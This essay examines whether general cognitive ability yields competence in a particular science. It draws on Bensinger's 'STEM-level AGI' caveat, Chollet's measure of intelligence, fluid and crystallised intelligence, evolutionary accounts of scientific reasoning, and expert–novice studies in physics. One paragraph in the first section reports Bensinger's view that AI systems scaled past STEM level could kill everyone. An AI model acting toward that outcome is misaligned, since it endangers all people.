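# General cognitive ability and competence in particular sciences

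## The claim, and what is meant by general ability

General cognitive ability consists of reasoning, memory, abstraction and the capacity to learn, none of which is specific to one subject. Competence in a science means being able to do the work of that science reliably now. It also requires field knowledge, which includes the facts, concepts, methods, judgement and practical skill of that science. Field knowledge has to be learned, so a mind can have plenty of general ability and still lack competence in a particular science.

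A gifted student of languages who has never taken a physics course is asked to draw the path a ball will take after it rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table. Anyone with a working grasp of Newton's first law draws a straight line, because nothing pushes the ball sideways once it has left the tube. Without that law, the student may think hard about moving objects she has seen and decide that the ball will keep curving for a while. In a series of experiments published from 1980 onwards, about 36 per cent of the paths participants predicted were curved, and about 49 per cent among those with no formal physics education.

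Her mistake need not come from weak reasoning. When experimenters describe the tube as a garden hose and the ball as water, people tend to predict the straight path correctly, presumably because they have watched water leave a hose. But field knowledge has to mean more than having taken a course. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported in 1980 on a Johns Hopkins University study in which Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green found that many students who had taken at least one physics course still reasoned as medieval Europeans did, as if a moving body carried an "impetus" that gradually runs out.

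### Bensinger's claim

An AI could be in the student's position, according to Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He raised the point only in passing. In April 2023 he listed ten reasons for his pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. By general intelligence he usually means "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc." (category theory is a very abstract branch of mathematics), even though evolution never selected anyone for skill at either. This defines general intelligence by what it lets people do, without saying what it is.

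Bensinger allowed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, might already be an AGI on some definitions, so he used the term "STEM-level AGI" (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) to set a higher threshold. An AI reaches that level when it has the basic mental machinery for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences. He added in a footnote that such an AI could still lack physics ability "for the same reason many smart humans can't solve physics problems," since it might have the machinery without the knowledge.

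Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some machinery in the human brain makes all of the hard sciences possible for people.
2. An AI is a STEM-level AGI if it has machinery that does the same job about as well.
3. In people this machinery does not produce ability in a science by itself. Knowledge of the science has to come on top, and many clever people never acquire it.
4. Having the machinery does not by itself supply an AI with the knowledge either.
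5. So a STEM-level AGI could lack ability in physics.

Bensinger concludes only that a general reasoner without physics is possible, and gives no estimate of how likely one is. Training an AI on an enormous body of text will probably teach it a good deal of physics, even if nobody intends that. In that case the argument would still hold, but such reasoners would be rare. The first premise is also open to question, since the sciences might draw on partly different cognitive mechanisms.

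An earlier version of the footnote appeared in a comment by Bensinger on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was replying to Nuño Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), which explained why Sempere was uneasy about high estimates of the risk from AGI, such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070. The comment contained the caveat in nearly its final form, in brackets, with "artificial general intelligence" where the April post has "STEM-level". Bensinger returned to the caveat when the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a version of the case for AGI ruin with explicit premises and a conclusion. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* includes the caveat in the definition of STEM-level AGI and adds a cause, "lack of familiarity with the field". It also changes "the same reason" that smart people fail at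 physics to "reasons", with unfamiliarity as an example, which leaves room for others, such as poor mathematics.

How much the caveat matters to Bensinger's wider case depends on how long an AI would take to acquire the knowledge it lacks. Much of what he means by calling general intelligence powerful is that science is powerful, and that having all the sciences at once is worth more than the sum of their separate impacts, because insights in one field lead to insights in others. An AI with the machinery for science but not the knowledge provides none of this until it acquires the knowledge. The structured argument addresses this with a separate premise, that developers will by default scale early STEM-level AGIs until these systems understand their situation and could kill everyone, so the definition alone does not have to establish the danger. Bensinger also thinks that humanity will very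 likely destroy itself within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI, and plausibly within months. On that schedule, a gap in an AI's knowledge of physics would matter a great deal if it took ten years to fill, but not if it took an afternoon.

### Performing and learning

Whether a mind with general ability is also competent in physics depends on what "ability" means. It may mean that the mind can do a wide range of intellectual tasks now (the performing reading), or that it can learn to do them, given time and something to learn from (the learning reading).

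The mathematician I. J. Good used the performing sense in 1966, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Eric Drexler quotes the passage in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Because physics is an intellectual activity, Good's machine surpasses every physicist at physics by definition. A machine that excelled at everything else but failed at mechanics would not be ultraintelligent, and we would learn nothing about how minds work from saying so.

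The learning sense is common in psychology. According to *Human Cognitive Architecture as an Intelligent Natural Information Processing System*, a 2025 review, psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean the capability to learn quickly and effectively how to handle novel situations in different domains, and "expertise" to mean a high level of performance on familiar kinds of task in one domain. In this sense, "general ability implies competence" is false, as the language student shows. To say she has general ability is to say that for each science there is some course of study after which she could do its work, but she need not have taken that course.

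Arguments about AI can shift between the learning and performing senses of general ability. Someone observes that a system picks up unfamiliar tasks quickly, concludes that it is generally intelligent, and infers that it must be good at physics. The observation supports general ability in the learning sense, but the inference requires the performing sense. This shift does less harm the faster the system learns. If the student could master mechanics in the minute before she answered, the distinction would not matter. In practice, the two senses differ by the time and material that learning takes.

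### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and the common factor that statistical analysis extracts from these scores is called *g*. Raymond Cattell wanted to measure *g* in adults without also measuring their schooling, and in 1943 he proposed that adult ability comes in two kinds. Fluid ability is a general power to perceive relations between things, whether new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consists of long-established habits of discrimination in a particular field. People first form these habits using fluid ability, but no longer need fresh insight to use them. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints a 1941 letter in which Cattell compares crystallised ability to "a dead coral formation" whose outline shows how far the living process once reached.

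Brown concludes from the correspondence that the idea was Donald Hebb's. Hebb had been testing patients after brain surgery and found that injury in adulthood could wreck some abilities and spare others. A patient might rate as a superior adult in vocabulary and as a seven-year-old in remembering designs. He explained this with an "intelligence A", direct intellectual power, and an "intelligence B", the lasting changes it produces in how a person perceives and approaches problems. Hebb was contrasting the capacity to form new patterns of response with the working of patterns already formed, and he denied that the contrast was between intelligence and knowledge. A physicist who looks at the ball in the tube and immediately sees a question about forces is using a pattern already formed, one that the language student has the power to form but hasn't.

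The distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence does not quite match the one between performing and learning. *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, a 2024 study, defines fluid intelligence as the use of deliberate procedures on novel problems that a person cannot solve with previously acquired knowledge. Because solving such a problem is itself a performance, a fluid-intelligence test measures the reasoning side of general ability directly and the capacity to learn only by implication.

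Crystallised intelligence is broader than knowledge of a science. In the model of human abilities that most researchers now use, named after Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, it covers knowledge that a culture values and expects its members to share, while specialised knowledge is a separate factor. Rusche and Ziegler (2023), in *Measuring Domain-Specific Knowledge*, built a German test of this separate factor and gave it to 1,450 people, 415 of them members of Mensa, a society for people with an IQ of 130 or more. Across the 16 subjects that passed their checks, the median correlation between knowledge of one subject and knowledge of another was only .19. The correlation was highest between chemistry and physics, at .52, and was .01 between chemistry and modern literature.

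If general ability were enough to produce field knowledge, people who knew a lot about one subject should know a lot about the rest, but that tendency appears weak in these figures. It is probably stronger than it appears, because each participant answered just three questions per subject and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically, which makes the scores noisy and lowers the correlations. Still, a sample that mixes very able people with a more ordinary group should raise the correlations if ability helps in every subject.

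Cattell proposed an explanation for why able people can be ignorant of whole fields. In the formulation quoted in *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*, this year's crystallised ability depends on last year's fluid ability and last year's interest in school work and abstract problems. People invest their fluid ability in particular subjects, as the student did in languages. As a result, according to *Knowledge Is Power for Medical Assistants*, a study of vocational knowledge, people usually gain expertise in only a few domains, and learning in one domain is unrelated to learning in another or even interferes with it.

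### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave a formula for the learning sense of general ability in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty.

The *scope* is the range of tasks over which one measures ability. Chollet holds that no mind, including the human mind, is general without qualification. Humans can find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a plane, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a crude rule that always jumps to the farthest point. A task is within a system's scope if it has some value and some course of training would bring the system to a sufficient level at it. This condition is a formal version of the learning reading.

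*Skill* is the average score that a finished method for doing the task earns on test cases. *Priors* are everything relevant to the task that the system contains before training starts. *Experience* is the relevant, new information that training then provides. If a fast learner absorbs everything from the first ten of a hundred lessons, only those ten count as experience, while all hundred count for a slow learner who needs them all. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test's demands differ from what training prepared the system for. It is zero if the simplest method that handles the training cases perfectly also does well enough on the test.

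Chollet measures the last three in a common unit. He takes the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough and asks what fraction of it the system already holds (priors), what fraction the training data could supply (experience), and what fraction is still missing when one has both the original system and the simplest method that fits the training cases (generalisation difficulty). With the subscripts trimmed, his formula is

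$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

where *T* runs over the tasks in the scope, ω is the value one places on a task, θ is the level of skill that counts as sufficient, and *C* runs over the courses of training that get the system to that level, each with probability *p*. *G* stands for generalisation difficulty, *P* for priors and *E* for experience.

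An example with invented numbers shows how the measure works. Suppose there is one task in mechanics, with its value and the required skill both set at 1, and only one course of training. A student who starts with 0.1 of the solution, gets 0.3 from training and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. A slower student with the same start and difficulty, who needs 0.8 from training to reach the same level, scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. If a program's makers wrote 0.95 of the solution into it, its generalisation difficulty is at most 0.05, so it scores about 0.05 at most, even though it does the task as well as the two students.

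A mind that knows no physics loses nothing on this measure as long as it could learn physics. Its ignorance even raises its score, because prior knowledge is in the denominator. Competence is poor evidence of intelligence because, as Chollet points out, developers can give a system skill at a task they know in advance by using unlimited prior knowledge or training data.

None of this shows that the learning sense is the correct one. Chollet wanted a definition that would help people build better tests, and he does not claim that his is the only true one. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The doubt seems fair, because a physicist too old to learn a new field quickly may still reason superbly about her own, and most people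 would call that intelligence too.

### Learning capacity and competence in AI systems

Drexler used that observation to criticize the whole debate over superintelligence. In the Future of Humanity Institute report, he notes that people call a child intelligent for its capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for competence. Learning capacity and competence are so closely linked in ordinary human life that nobody needs to separate them, but a person can have one without the other. Drexler imagines an expert who can no longer form long-term memories, because of a drug or a neurological defect, but still produces brilliant solutions. He uses the same case in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, where the adult with amnesia shows great expertise but learns nothing.

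The amnesiac expert doesn't fit a simple division between ability and knowledge. This person can still reason but has lost the capacity to learn, which this report counts as part of general ability. The parts of general ability can therefore fail separately.

Drexler argues that separating learning from acting is standard practice in AI. Engineers train a system and then release a fixed version, which can act without learning. Another copy may learn without acting. A system can acquire another's knowledge by download, without instruction or study. Language models fit this description fairly well. They absorb most of their knowledge from a vast quantity of text in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of their training. Developers then usually train them further, which turns some into *reasoning models* that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. After release,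 a model's internal settings normally stay fixed, so during use it can learn only from the material it is given.

"Generally intelligent" could describe either a training process or the model it produces. In Chollet's scheme, the training algorithm is the "intelligent system", and the trained network is a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities. Someone who asks whether an AI could lack physics may be asking about either. A trained model lacks physics if its training didn't teach it any. For the training process, the question is whether it could produce a model competent in physics from suitable data, and it might well be able to even when a particular model is ignorant of the subject.

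*Benchmarks*, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, mostly measure performance. A high score on a physics benchmark is evidence that the model can currently do the kind of physics tested, but much weaker evidence about how it would do in a science its training left out.

### The four possible cases

General ability and field knowledge can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, fits two of them because it has field knowledge of Go but not of other subjects.

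| General ability | Field knowledge | Competent in the field now? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A working physicist |
| Yes | No | No | The language student; a STEM-level AGI that has not learned physics |
| No | Yes | Yes, within the field | AlphaGo playing Go |
| No | No | No | AlphaGo facing a physics problem |

The yes-or-no entries are a simplification, since both properties come in degrees. Most people who fall between the rows have some general ability and know a little physics.

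Field knowledge without general ability exists in games. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" AI for systems that have superhuman capacity in restricted applications and fall far below people elsewhere. It is less clear whether a savant could cover a whole science. Bensinger suspects that in principle one could build a narrow system that matches smart humans across all the work of one hard science while lacking the machinery for the others, but he strongly expects general reasoners to reach that level first. He points out that AlphaGo only has to consider sequences of board positions, while the physical world is too complicated to simulate in full, so a system that reasons about it must keep choosing how much detail to model and which questions to work on. He thinks the rules of thumb for such choices have to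 be very general. If so, a system able to do all of physics would already have much of what it needs for chemistry.

Many people reason well without knowing a particular field, because people learn to reason first. The student could reason well years before anyone would have taught her mechanics, and in those years she could choose to study something else. A language model learns both reasoning and physics largely from the same pretraining text, so Bensinger's analogy with smart humans holds for it only if its reasoning can develop without its knowledge of physics.

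## Does one set of mental machinery serve every science?

Bensinger's comparison with clever people who cannot do physics also assumes that one kind of reasoning serves all the sciences. If physics needed mental machinery of its own, an AI without it might reason very well about chemistry and economics and still fail to learn physics, however many textbooks it read.

His case for shared machinery comes from human evolution. In the MIRI essay, he finds it striking that people evolved abilities that made all the sciences possible at once, although the brain did not evolve to do any of them.

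1. People succeed in many sciences, from particle physics to ecology.
2. Natural selection did not shape their brains for science.
3. So whatever makes them succeed is not specific to any one science.
4. So a system with the same machinery could learn all the sciences that people have learned.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two alone. The brain could contain several separate tools that evolved for other jobs, each of which happens to suit a different science. A feel for how objects move might serve for mechanics, and a feel for what other people are thinking might serve for psychology. A system could then have the tool for psychology and lack the one for mechanics, even though neither evolved for science. So whether step 3 holds depends on what the brain evolved to do and how far its parts work together.

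### What the brain evolved to do

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, accepted that people can do science and that selection could not have fitted them for it. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he argued that selection improves a creature only as far as it needs to survive its rivals, so it cannot build an organ far beyond present needs. He put the brain sizes of apes, "savages" and civilised people in the ratio 10 to 26 to 32. He believed a forager's life required little more thought than an animal's, and that a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for it. The surplus looked to him as if it had been prepared for civilisation, and he inferred that a higher intelligence had guided human development.

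Much of Wallace's evidence was racist and wrong. He ranked races by skull volume, which he treated as a measure of intellect, and claimed that whole peoples hunted with no more intelligence than a jaguar uses to fish. But the puzzle doesn't depend on that evidence, because calculus was useless in the Stone Age and people whose ancestors all lived by foraging can still learn it.

Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, answers Wallace with two hypotheses, and the first is about food. Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other predators need many generations to evolve a way round these defences, but humans reason their way round them within a lifetime, using intuitive theories of how objects, places, living things and minds behave. They share the results through language.

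Pinker's best illustration is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters recognize an occupied burrow by the insects at its mouth. They burn crust from old termite nests there because it gives off heavy smoke, watch where else the smoke comes out, and seal those exits. Once, after several holes had turned up nothing, a man knotted the end of a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the knot rattled. His companions listened at the surface, dug where they heard the knot, and found the animal on the first attempt. Such hunts make it hard to agree with Wallace that foraging takes little thought. Foraging also takes a great deal of learning. Pinker cites figures showing that men in foraging societies bring in fewer calories than they eat until they are 18, and that their output peaks at 32.

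The second hypothesis is meant to explain how thinking about concrete things like armadillos could extend to algebra. Pinker calls it *metaphorical abstraction*, the reuse of ideas about physical things for abstract ones. English speakers say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul, and also that a light went from green to red. The logic carries over with the words, since in both cases the thing is now in the second state and no longer in the first. Ideas about force, such as the idea that an object would have stayed put without a push, carry over to causes in general in the same way. Pinker regards the value of a variable and the cause of a change as the basic elements of scientific thinking, and he derives the first from position in space and the second from force.

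On this account, step 3 is about half right. The original tools are specific to space, force, living things and minds, but the ability to reuse and combine them is general. If Pinker is right, it would also be hard for a mind to lack the machinery for physics alone, because a mind with no grasp of position and force would have trouble with variables and causes in every science.

The evidence suggests that people reuse spatial thinking for some abstract subjects. Small children make errors that they cannot have copied from adults, such as asking for "any reading behind the dinner" when they mean after it, and in experiments simple spatial tasks interfere with people's thinking about time and possession. But nobody has shown in this way that physicists depend on spatial thinking to do physics. Pinker also proposes looking in the human genome for signs of selection on genes that affect intelligence,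 language and social life. Such signs would support his first hypothesis but would not affect the case for the second.

He adds that the puzzle is smaller than Wallace thought, because science does not come naturally to people. Without teaching, they rely on the impetus theory, which led people to predict curved paths in the tube experiments. Evolution left people able to learn Newton's mechanics, but they still have to be taught it.

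### Tracking as early science

Louis Liebenberg denies the second premise. He gave up a degree in physics and mathematics to learn tracking from hunters in the Kalahari. In *Tracking Science* (2013), he argues that tracking requires the same intellectual abilities as modern physics. If so, selection did favour scientific reasoning, because people who could do it got more food.

Liebenberg distinguishes two ways of following an animal. In *systematic* tracking, the hunter goes from one sign to the next and relies on generalisations from experience, such as what a porcupine's footprint looks like. This works on soft sand, but on hard ground the signs are too sparse and the animal gets away. In *speculative* tracking, the hunter forms a hypothesis about what the animal was doing and where it was heading, goes straight to where the next signs should be, and revises the hypothesis if they aren't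 there. Physicists likewise explain visible evidence by something unseen, as when they infer a particle from the trail it leaves in a detector.

Liebenberg gives an example of his own, from the tracks of a caracal, a wild cat, near Cape Town. The cat had pounced to the left, twisted round and jumped back to the right, and there was no trace of prey. He first supposed that it had chased a mouse. But a mouse's claws should have marked the sand, and the prints of the second jump were deep although the jump had covered hardly any distance. The next morning it occurred to him that the cat had pounced on a bird and then leapt straight up to catch it in the air, which he had not known a caracal could do.

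This is a good example of scientific reasoning, but the man doing it had studied physics at university, so the hunters themselves are better evidence. The philosopher Peter Carruthers reports in *The roots of scientific reasoning* that the !Xõ of the Kalahari work out what jackals' night calls mean by studying the animals' tracks the next day, and that zoologists have only recently confirmed some of what the !Xõ know about nocturnal animals. Their poisoned arrows take between 6 and 48 hours to kill, so a party of two to four men may have to track a wounded animal for days. As they track it, they propose explanations of the signs they find, argue about them, and drop those that fail.

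Carruthers claims that the mental processes in tracking and science are broadly the same, though he does not call tracking science, because the hunters want to eat one particular animal and are not trying to understand nature in general. He thinks that people are born with the essentials: separate systems for intuitive physics, biology and psychology, perhaps with a sense of number; a language faculty that joins their outputs; imagination; and principles for choosing the best explanation. Interpreting a single scuff in the dust may require intuitive physics, biology and psychology together, since the hunter has to consider how a hoof strikes the ground, which animals walk that way, and what a thirsty one would want. He argues that hunters could hardly learn the principles of good explanation from their elders, because nobody states them, boys mostly teach themselves by following lizards and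 insects around the camp, and a listener who lacked the principles could not make sense of the hunting stories told at night.

The theory has weak points. Carruthers admits that he found no direct evidence that trackers prefer simpler hypotheses, as scientists do, though he strongly expects that they do. The evidence for the dates is also indirect. Liebenberg infers that speculative tracking began at least 70,000 years ago because South African finds show that people had bows by about then, and a hunter needs to predict an animal's movements to get within bowshot. In his slides for *The CyberTracker Story* (2026), he lists the need to show that tracking, physics and mathematics involve the same reasoning.

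Mathematics seems to me the hardest part to show, and a tracker has little occasion for it.

Carruthers concedes that a mind trained in mathematics may differ fundamentally from one without that training. If so, the mental abilities people are born with fall further short of what science requires than he suggests.

If he and Liebenberg are nonetheless broadly right, the second premise becomes the weaker claim that selection shaped human brains for forming and testing explanations, but not for any particular science. This change strengthens the argument. In Bensinger's version, the brain's ability to do science is a lucky accident, but if the brain evolved to explain unfamiliar signs, there is a reason to expect it to be good at explaining other things.

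### How far the machinery reaches

The existing sciences are an odd sample for testing the first premise, which looks like the safest, because a subject in which people always failed would never have become a science. The linguist Noam Chomsky calls the machinery the "science-forming capacity" and treats it as a biological endowment that leads people to construct certain kinds of theory. On his account, a science results when one of these theories happens to fit some part of the world. In an essay on chomsky.info (2020), he argues that the properties that give the human mind its scope should also limit the questions it can ask and answer. He therefore separates *problems*, which humans can address, from *mysteries*, which they cannot, though some other kind of mind perhaps could.

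Chomsky's favourite historical case is motion. He recounts on chomsky.info that Descartes believed he had shown that the world is a machine. Newton's gravity then turned out to act across empty space, as no machine of the time could, and Newton himself found the idea absurd. Chomsky concludes that physicists never came to find gravity intelligible and settled for an intelligible theory of it. But that theory predicts the motions of the planets very well. The case shows that people can do a science whose subject they cannot picture, as long as they can write down the mathematics.

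*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum post about AI risk, takes the opposite view to Chomsky's. It argues that human thought is *Turing-complete*, meaning that with enough time and memory it could carry out any computation a computer can. People could then model anything that has a mathematical description, using pen and paper to make up for their small working memory. The post adds that if human minds had real gaps, we would see octopuses succeeding by methods we could never understand. A commenter replies that Turing-completeness is a very low bar that simple machines meet, and that having a universal machine does not make it easy to find a program that does what one wants. The reply seems right. Even if a student's brain can run quantum mechanics in principle, she may still be unable to discover or learn it.

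The same commenter credits human success to language and culture, which let people pool what they learn and build better instruments. The timing supports this, since anatomically modern humans appeared about 100,000 years ago, by the date Carruthers uses, but scientific knowledge began to grow explosively only about five centuries ago. Brains alone cannot explain that growth, and Carruthers points to printing, instruments, leisure and a culture of free debate. Scientists also need written records because nobody can hold all the data in mind, and they need critics because they miss flaws in their own reasoning. "The same machinery" in step 4 must therefore include much that is outside the brain. Training on text gives an AI recorded knowledge as well as reasoning ability, but not a laboratory.

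Every science has people who succeed at it, but it does not follow that any one person could succeed at all of them. Some people might have an aptitude for mathematics and others for biology, so that each science is within reach of someone. Wallace quotes Francis Galton's finding that the top mathematics candidates at Cambridge often earned more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list, who were themselves fairly able. Pinker holds that everyone can learn the components of modern knowledge, but he offers no test of this claim.

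Nobody masters all the sciences, but lack of time explains this more simply than differences in mental machinery do. The common factor in mental test scores, *g*, suggests that much of the machinery is shared. An AI that reads quickly and works indefinitely could cover far more sciences than any person if time is the main obstacle. But if biologists and physicists rely on different machinery, copying what makes someone a good biologist might not produce a good physicist.

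### The dispute over "general"

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly over whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence only seems general to humans themselves. He gave the example of chess, saying that humans are bad at it because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play, and that machines beat them easily.

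Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought brains and today's large AI models come close to this. As for chess, he found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented it.

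Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors replied at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people call themselves general only because they measure generality by what people do. Evolution made humans good at moving and seeing, which are hard for machines, but left them poor at chess, which is easy for machines. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards. They answer Hassabis that real people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

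That answer refutes universality, but Hassabis had not claimed that any finite system is universal in practice. Chess shows that humans reach a low ceiling in one game, which is little evidence about how many subjects they can learn. The paper is least convincing where it describes people as adapting well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". People can learn quantum mechanics, which they did not evolve to address. This is Wallace's puzzle, and it is the best evidence that the human range extends well beyond ancestral tasks. Even if people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, that fraction may include every science.

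### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to mathematics. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method beats any other when one averages over all possible problems. Take a finite set of options, each with a score from a finite list, and let *f* be any assignment of scores to options. For any two methods *a* and *b* that never try the same option twice,

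$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, b)$$

where *d* is the sequence of scores that a method finds in its first *m* tries, and the sum runs over every possible *f*. Whatever one method gains on some assignments, it loses on others.

A similar theorem holds for learning. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of four cases, and a learner has seen that the first three are 1. Two rules fit these cases, one that assigns 1 to the fourth and one that assigns 0. A learner that expects the pattern to continue is right under the first rule, and one that expects it to break is right under the second, so if both rules count equally, the two learners do equally well on average.

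So a learner, whether a brain or an AI system, can do well only by assuming something about the problems it will meet. But the theorem gives every possible rule equal weight, and nearly all possible rules are patternless. Written as a table, a rule for ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 entries, and fewer than one such rule in 16 million has a description even 25 bits shorter than the table. The world that the sciences study is far more regular. A learner that assumes simple causes and stable laws could therefore outperform other learners in physics, chemistry and biology alike, while doing worse only on problems that no science contains.

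The theorem does not favour specialists either. Averaged over all possible problems, a system built for proteins does no better than random guessing. The paper restates the theorem as a claim about resources, that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. That is a separate argument, and it does not apply to a system that needs to learn only a few dozen sciences.

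Another part of the paper gives better support for specialisation. When engineers train one system on several tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity and make it worse at each, an effect known as *negative transfer*. Some large models reduce this conflict by sending each input to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system might match a specialist by developing such divisions internally. A generally capable AI could then be weak in one science because the part that handles it is poor, even though the same training process built all the parts.

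### Competence without general machinery

AlphaGo has the opposite combination, skill in one field without the machinery for others. It chose its moves using one neural network to propose promising ones, another to estimate who was winning, and a search through possible later positions. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Bensinger counts its successor AlphaZero as more general because it learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, by playing against itself. The training method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

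AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, has a narrow scientific competence. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the protein's building blocks. It learned from structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. It also compares the sequence with related ones from other organisms, because parts of a protein that change together over evolution often touch. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose structures had not been published, its median accuracy score was about 92 out of 100. Goldfeder and colleagues treat it as the prime example of what specialisation can achieve.

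However, AlphaFold does only one job within biology. It cannot decide which protein is worth studying, plan an experiment or notice that a result undermines a theory. People chose the problem, designed the network to suit it and collected the data over decades. In Bensinger's terms, the programmers had already solved the problems a general reasoner would have to solve itself.

So AlphaFold does not count against his prediction that general reasoners will match scientists across a whole field before narrow systems do. He expects general reasoners to come first in open-heart surgery too, when it is done in an ordinary, messy operating theatre. General intelligence evolved very early, which suggests to him that general solutions are easier to find than narrow ones for work this varied.

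The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks. Being good at physics gave our ancestors no advantage, so evolution never selected for minds specialized in it. We therefore can't infer from evolution whether general or specialized minds are easier to find in a deliberate search for both. The variety of scientific work is a better reason to expect general ability to serve every science. A working chemist reads papers, repairs equipment, writes code and argues with colleagues, and few of these skills are specific to chemistry. General-purpose models have begun to design proteins, which fits this prediction, although designing proteins is only one part of a field.

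## What knowledge of a science consists of

Even if every science uses the same kind of reasoning, a physicist and a chemist have learned different things, and many of those things are not facts. A student who had only memorised a physics textbook would still pick the wrong equation for many problems and would not be able to align a laser. Knowledge of a field divides roughly into five kinds.

| Kind | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
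|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and constants | The charge of the electron | The boiling point of ethanol | The number of human chromosomes |
| Concepts and their organisation | Treating falls, springs and collisions as cases of a few conservation laws | Grouping compounds by the cluster of atoms that makes them react alike | Grouping species by ancestry, so that whales go with mammals and not with fish |
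| Procedures | Drawing and adding up the forces on a body | Finding a solution's concentration by titration | Crossing two strains to see how a trait is inherited |
| Judgement about problems and results | Suspecting the equipment when a particle seems to outrun light | Suspecting traces of metal when a reaction seems to need no catalyst | Guessing whether a result in mice will hold in people |
| Tacit bench skill | Aligning a laser's mirrors | Coaxing crystals out of a solution | Seeing under a microscope that cells are unwell |

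General research skills, such as controlling variables, are not in the table because they serve in many sciences.

Factual knowledge is the easiest kind to test, but it is a poor guide to the other kinds. The National Academies' *How Experts Differ from Novices* describes a comparison of professional historians with gifted high-school students on the American Revolution. Historians who specialised in other subjects knew only about a third of the facts on a test, and several students outscored several historians. Both groups were then asked to interpret conflicting documents from the period. The historians, including medievalists and specialists on Asia, checked the documents against one another and proposed alternative explanations, while the students had no systematic way of dealing with the contradictions. History is not a laboratory science, but the comparison shows that a test of facts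 can reveal little about competence.

A procedure is of little use to someone who doesn't know when it applies. Students often solve practice problems because they know which chapter the problems came from, and then fail an exam that mixes chapters. Someone can pick E = mc² out of a list of formulas without knowing when to use it.

Judgement depends on knowing facts and also how they bear on each other. In 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, particles with very little mass, seemed to have travelled from Geneva slightly faster than light. Most physicists expected an error, partly because neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The main cause of the error was a badly connected cable. A clever outsider could easily have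 followed the argument about the exploding star, but would probably not have thought of it.

### How physicists organise what they know

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems into groups by how they would solve them. The undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics. Nobody had pencil and paper, so they had to sort the problems without solving them.

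The two groups made almost the same number of piles, 8.4 on average for the PhD students and 8.6 for the undergraduates, but sorted the problems by different criteria. All eight undergraduates grouped two problems about rotating discs, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the PhD students paired two problems that looked nothing alike, because both can be solved using the conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they were working out the physics first.

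Chi and her colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which objects and principles varied separately, so that two problems could both involve a spring but need different laws, and described how a few individuals sorted them. One undergraduate sorted almost entirely by objects. He labelled one pile "Conservation of Energy", but only because its two problems mentioned energy, and the main principle in both was the conservation of momentum. A professor's piles matched the intended principles on all but one problem. A fourth-year physics student came between the two. He recognised force problems as force problems, but kept separate piles for pulleys, springs and inclined planes.

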